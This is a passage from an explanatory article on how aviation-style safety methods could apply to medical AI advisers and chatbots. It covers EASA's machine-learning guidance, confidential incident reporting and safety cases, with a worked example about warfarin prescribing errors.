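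Confidential reporting suits doctors and pharmacists well. A doctor who almost prescribed clarithromycin because a tool approved it has good reason to keep quiet at work, but might tell an independent body that promised confidentiality. A few dozen such reports from different hospitals could reveal a bad update within days. Patients are poorly placed to report because, unlike pilots, they rarely know that something nearly went wrong.

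### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been adapting these methods to machine learning since 2020. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that acts largely by itself. An applicant must define the model's operational design domain, show that the training data cover it, and monitor whether the inputs stay within it once the aircraft is in service. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for the first two groups. It plans to apply these specifications to particular fields of aviation later.

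EASA's guidance assumes that the model stops learning before certification and stays fixed in service. A hospital could require the same by pinning the model to one version, but it would miss later improvements. The requirement about training data is harder to meet. A company that trains a model to recognise runways can list the airports, weather and light in its images, but a start-up that builds on a foundation model often can't describe the text its supplier used for training.

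### A safety case for medical answers

Makers of self-driving cars, aircraft and medical software could all use a safety case to justify a release. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

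The UN's draft rules for self-driving cars rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to notes of a UN meeting on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules. The UN chose this approach because no single test could show that a self-driving car is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts it with a "bright-line performance metric".

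Safety cases are already used in medicine too. The National Health Service in England requires a clinical safety case for health software it uses, and the FDA has recommended a similar document for infusion pumps since 2014. Neither policy covers the public chatbots that patients use at home.

A company selling an antibiotic adviser to hospitals might claim that, for adults whose current medication list it can read, its advice will lead to a dangerous prescription with warfarin in fewer than one case in 1,000. That depends on three smaller claims:

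- The tool overlooks warfarin on the list in at most 1 case in 1,000. Tests on past records support this.
- When it has found the warfarin, it gives dangerous advice in at most 1 case in 2,000. Benchmarks and clinicians' reviews support this.
- Doctors follow at most 40% of the dangerous advice. A trial with planted errors supports this.

If overlooking warfarin always leads to dangerous advice, the first two claims add up to 1.5 cases in 1,000, and doctors act on the advice in 0.6 cases in 1,000, so the overall claim holds. If the planted errors showed that tired doctors follow 80% of the bad advice, the figure would rise to 1.2 and the overall claim would fail, even though the software had not changed. A reviewer can see which number the argument depends on and challenge it. After updating the model, the company has to repeat the tests behind the first two claims, and also those behind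 the third if the answers now look more convincing.

The main objection to safety cases is that the company writes its own and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger, and the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by assuming its product is safe because it has had years of use and few complaints.

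A safety case is not enough if it stays in the company's files. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, criticised the SELF DRIVE Act because it does not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. A regulator should receive the safety case for an AI system that answers medical questions before the system is released, and reviewers whom the company did not choose should look for flaws in it.

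A general chatbot presents a different problem, because no company could honestly write a safety case for "any medical question from anyone". But OpenAI could write one for a single function, such as answering questions about the drugs listed in a user's connected medical records. The safety case would have to state which users and drugs the function covers, what happens when the drug list is out of date, and how often people follow a wrong answer. Measuring how often they do would require a study with real patients.
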